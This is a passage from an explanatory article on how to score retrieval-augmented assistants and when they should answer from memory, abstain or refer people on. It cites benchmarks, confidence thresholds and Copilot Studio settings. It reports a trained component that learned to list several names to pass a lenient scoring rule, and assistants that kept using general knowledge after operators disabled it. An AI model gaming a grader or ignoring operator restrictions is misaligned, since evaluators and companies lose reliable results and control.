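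Three labels are not enough for the conflicting condition. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for company assistants, gives a response no credit for recognizing a conflict if it says only that information is insufficient. An employee who is told that two versions of the handbook disagree can ask which is current, but a plain refusal may lead them to conclude that no rule exists.

The scoring rule can distort the results too. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) at first counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it. A component trained under the same rule learned to choose long answers that listed several names. Under a stricter rule, the system's score on one benchmark fell from 48.9 to 19.2, while the scores of simpler methods moved by only a few points. A rule that is too strict can instead make scores too low. Llama 3.1 8B often wrote a drug's name before its dose, and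 it scored 14.0 when only the first part of each answer counted and 27.5 when the whole answer did.

A language model acting as a judge can apply a more flexible rule. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) instructs its judge to accept different wording with the same meaning and to treat abstention as a separate verdict. People should still check a sample of the judge's decisions, particularly where a response both hedges and gives an answer.

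The test also has to be large enough to detect rare errors. If an assistant invents no answers to 300 unanswerable questions, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

### When to answer from memory

The same scoring can guide what the assistant should do once search has failed. If a wrong answer costs λ times as much as a right answer is worth, and the model has a probability p of being right, the expected value of answering is p − λ(1 − p). Answering is better than abstaining when

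p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 4 the threshold is 80%, and with λ = 19 it is 95%.

If an employee asks whether New Year's Day is a public holiday, the assistant can answer from memory, because its answer is almost certainly right and a mistake would be easy to discover. If the employee asks how much notice companies usually want before a holiday, it is better to label the answer, as in "I couldn't open the handbook, but two weeks is common." The employee then knows to check the figure before relying on it, so an error is less likely to do harm. If the question is about the carry-over rule, the assistant should decline and link to the handbook, because a general model won't have learned the rule and one trained on last year's handbook may have learned an outdated version.

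A hospital assistant needs a stricter policy. Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a drug for a child, and the search doesn't find the hospital's protocol. The model may remember a standard dose, but the protocol may set a lower one for some patients, and a busy nurse may overlook a label saying that the dose came from memory. The assistant should say that the protocol is unavailable and refer the nurse to a pharmacist, without giving a number.

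The results for Qwen3-14B also support caution in medicine and law. Without documents, it answered 73.0% of the health questions correctly before tuning and 66.7% after training on eight relevant documents. Both are above the threshold for λ = 1 but below the one for λ = 4. On the law questions, its best version scored 48.1%, so answering every question would lose points even with λ = 1. These are hard exam questions and the model is fairly small, so a stronger model would do better. Accuracy over a whole subject is also a poor guide to whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Using a threshold for each question requires reliable confidence figures, which most models lack unless they have been trained to state their measured success rate as their confidence.

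A company's software may not enforce the policy the company chooses. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, has a setting called "Use general knowledge". When it is on, an assistant that finds no answer in the company's sources falls back on what the model learned in training, according to a Microsoft support article. An older version of Microsoft's documentation advises turning the setting off for assistants that should keep to the company's own sources.

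Turning the setting off does not always work. Another Microsoft support article describes a customer whose assistant kept mixing learned knowledge into its answers after the customer had disabled the setting, and acknowledges that the setting may not be working as intended. Written instructions have also failed. In comments on a Microsoft event page (2025), one user reported that a SharePoint assistant still used general knowledge after being told not to, and another reported that the assistant used it consistently. These individual complaints do not show how often such failures occur. The model in *In RAG We Trust?* followed a similar instruction in every run with off-topic passages, but given these complaints, a company cannot assume that an instruction will work in its own system without testing it.

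A stricter method is not to call the model when search returns nothing. In *Knowledge Buddy behavior when no vector results found*, a post on the software company Pega's forum, a user asks whether one of Pega's products does this on purpose and whether customers can change it. Skipping the model prevents a made-up answer after an empty search, but it also blocks the answer about New Year's Day. It doesn't help when search returns the sick-leave page, because the software then passes that page to the model.
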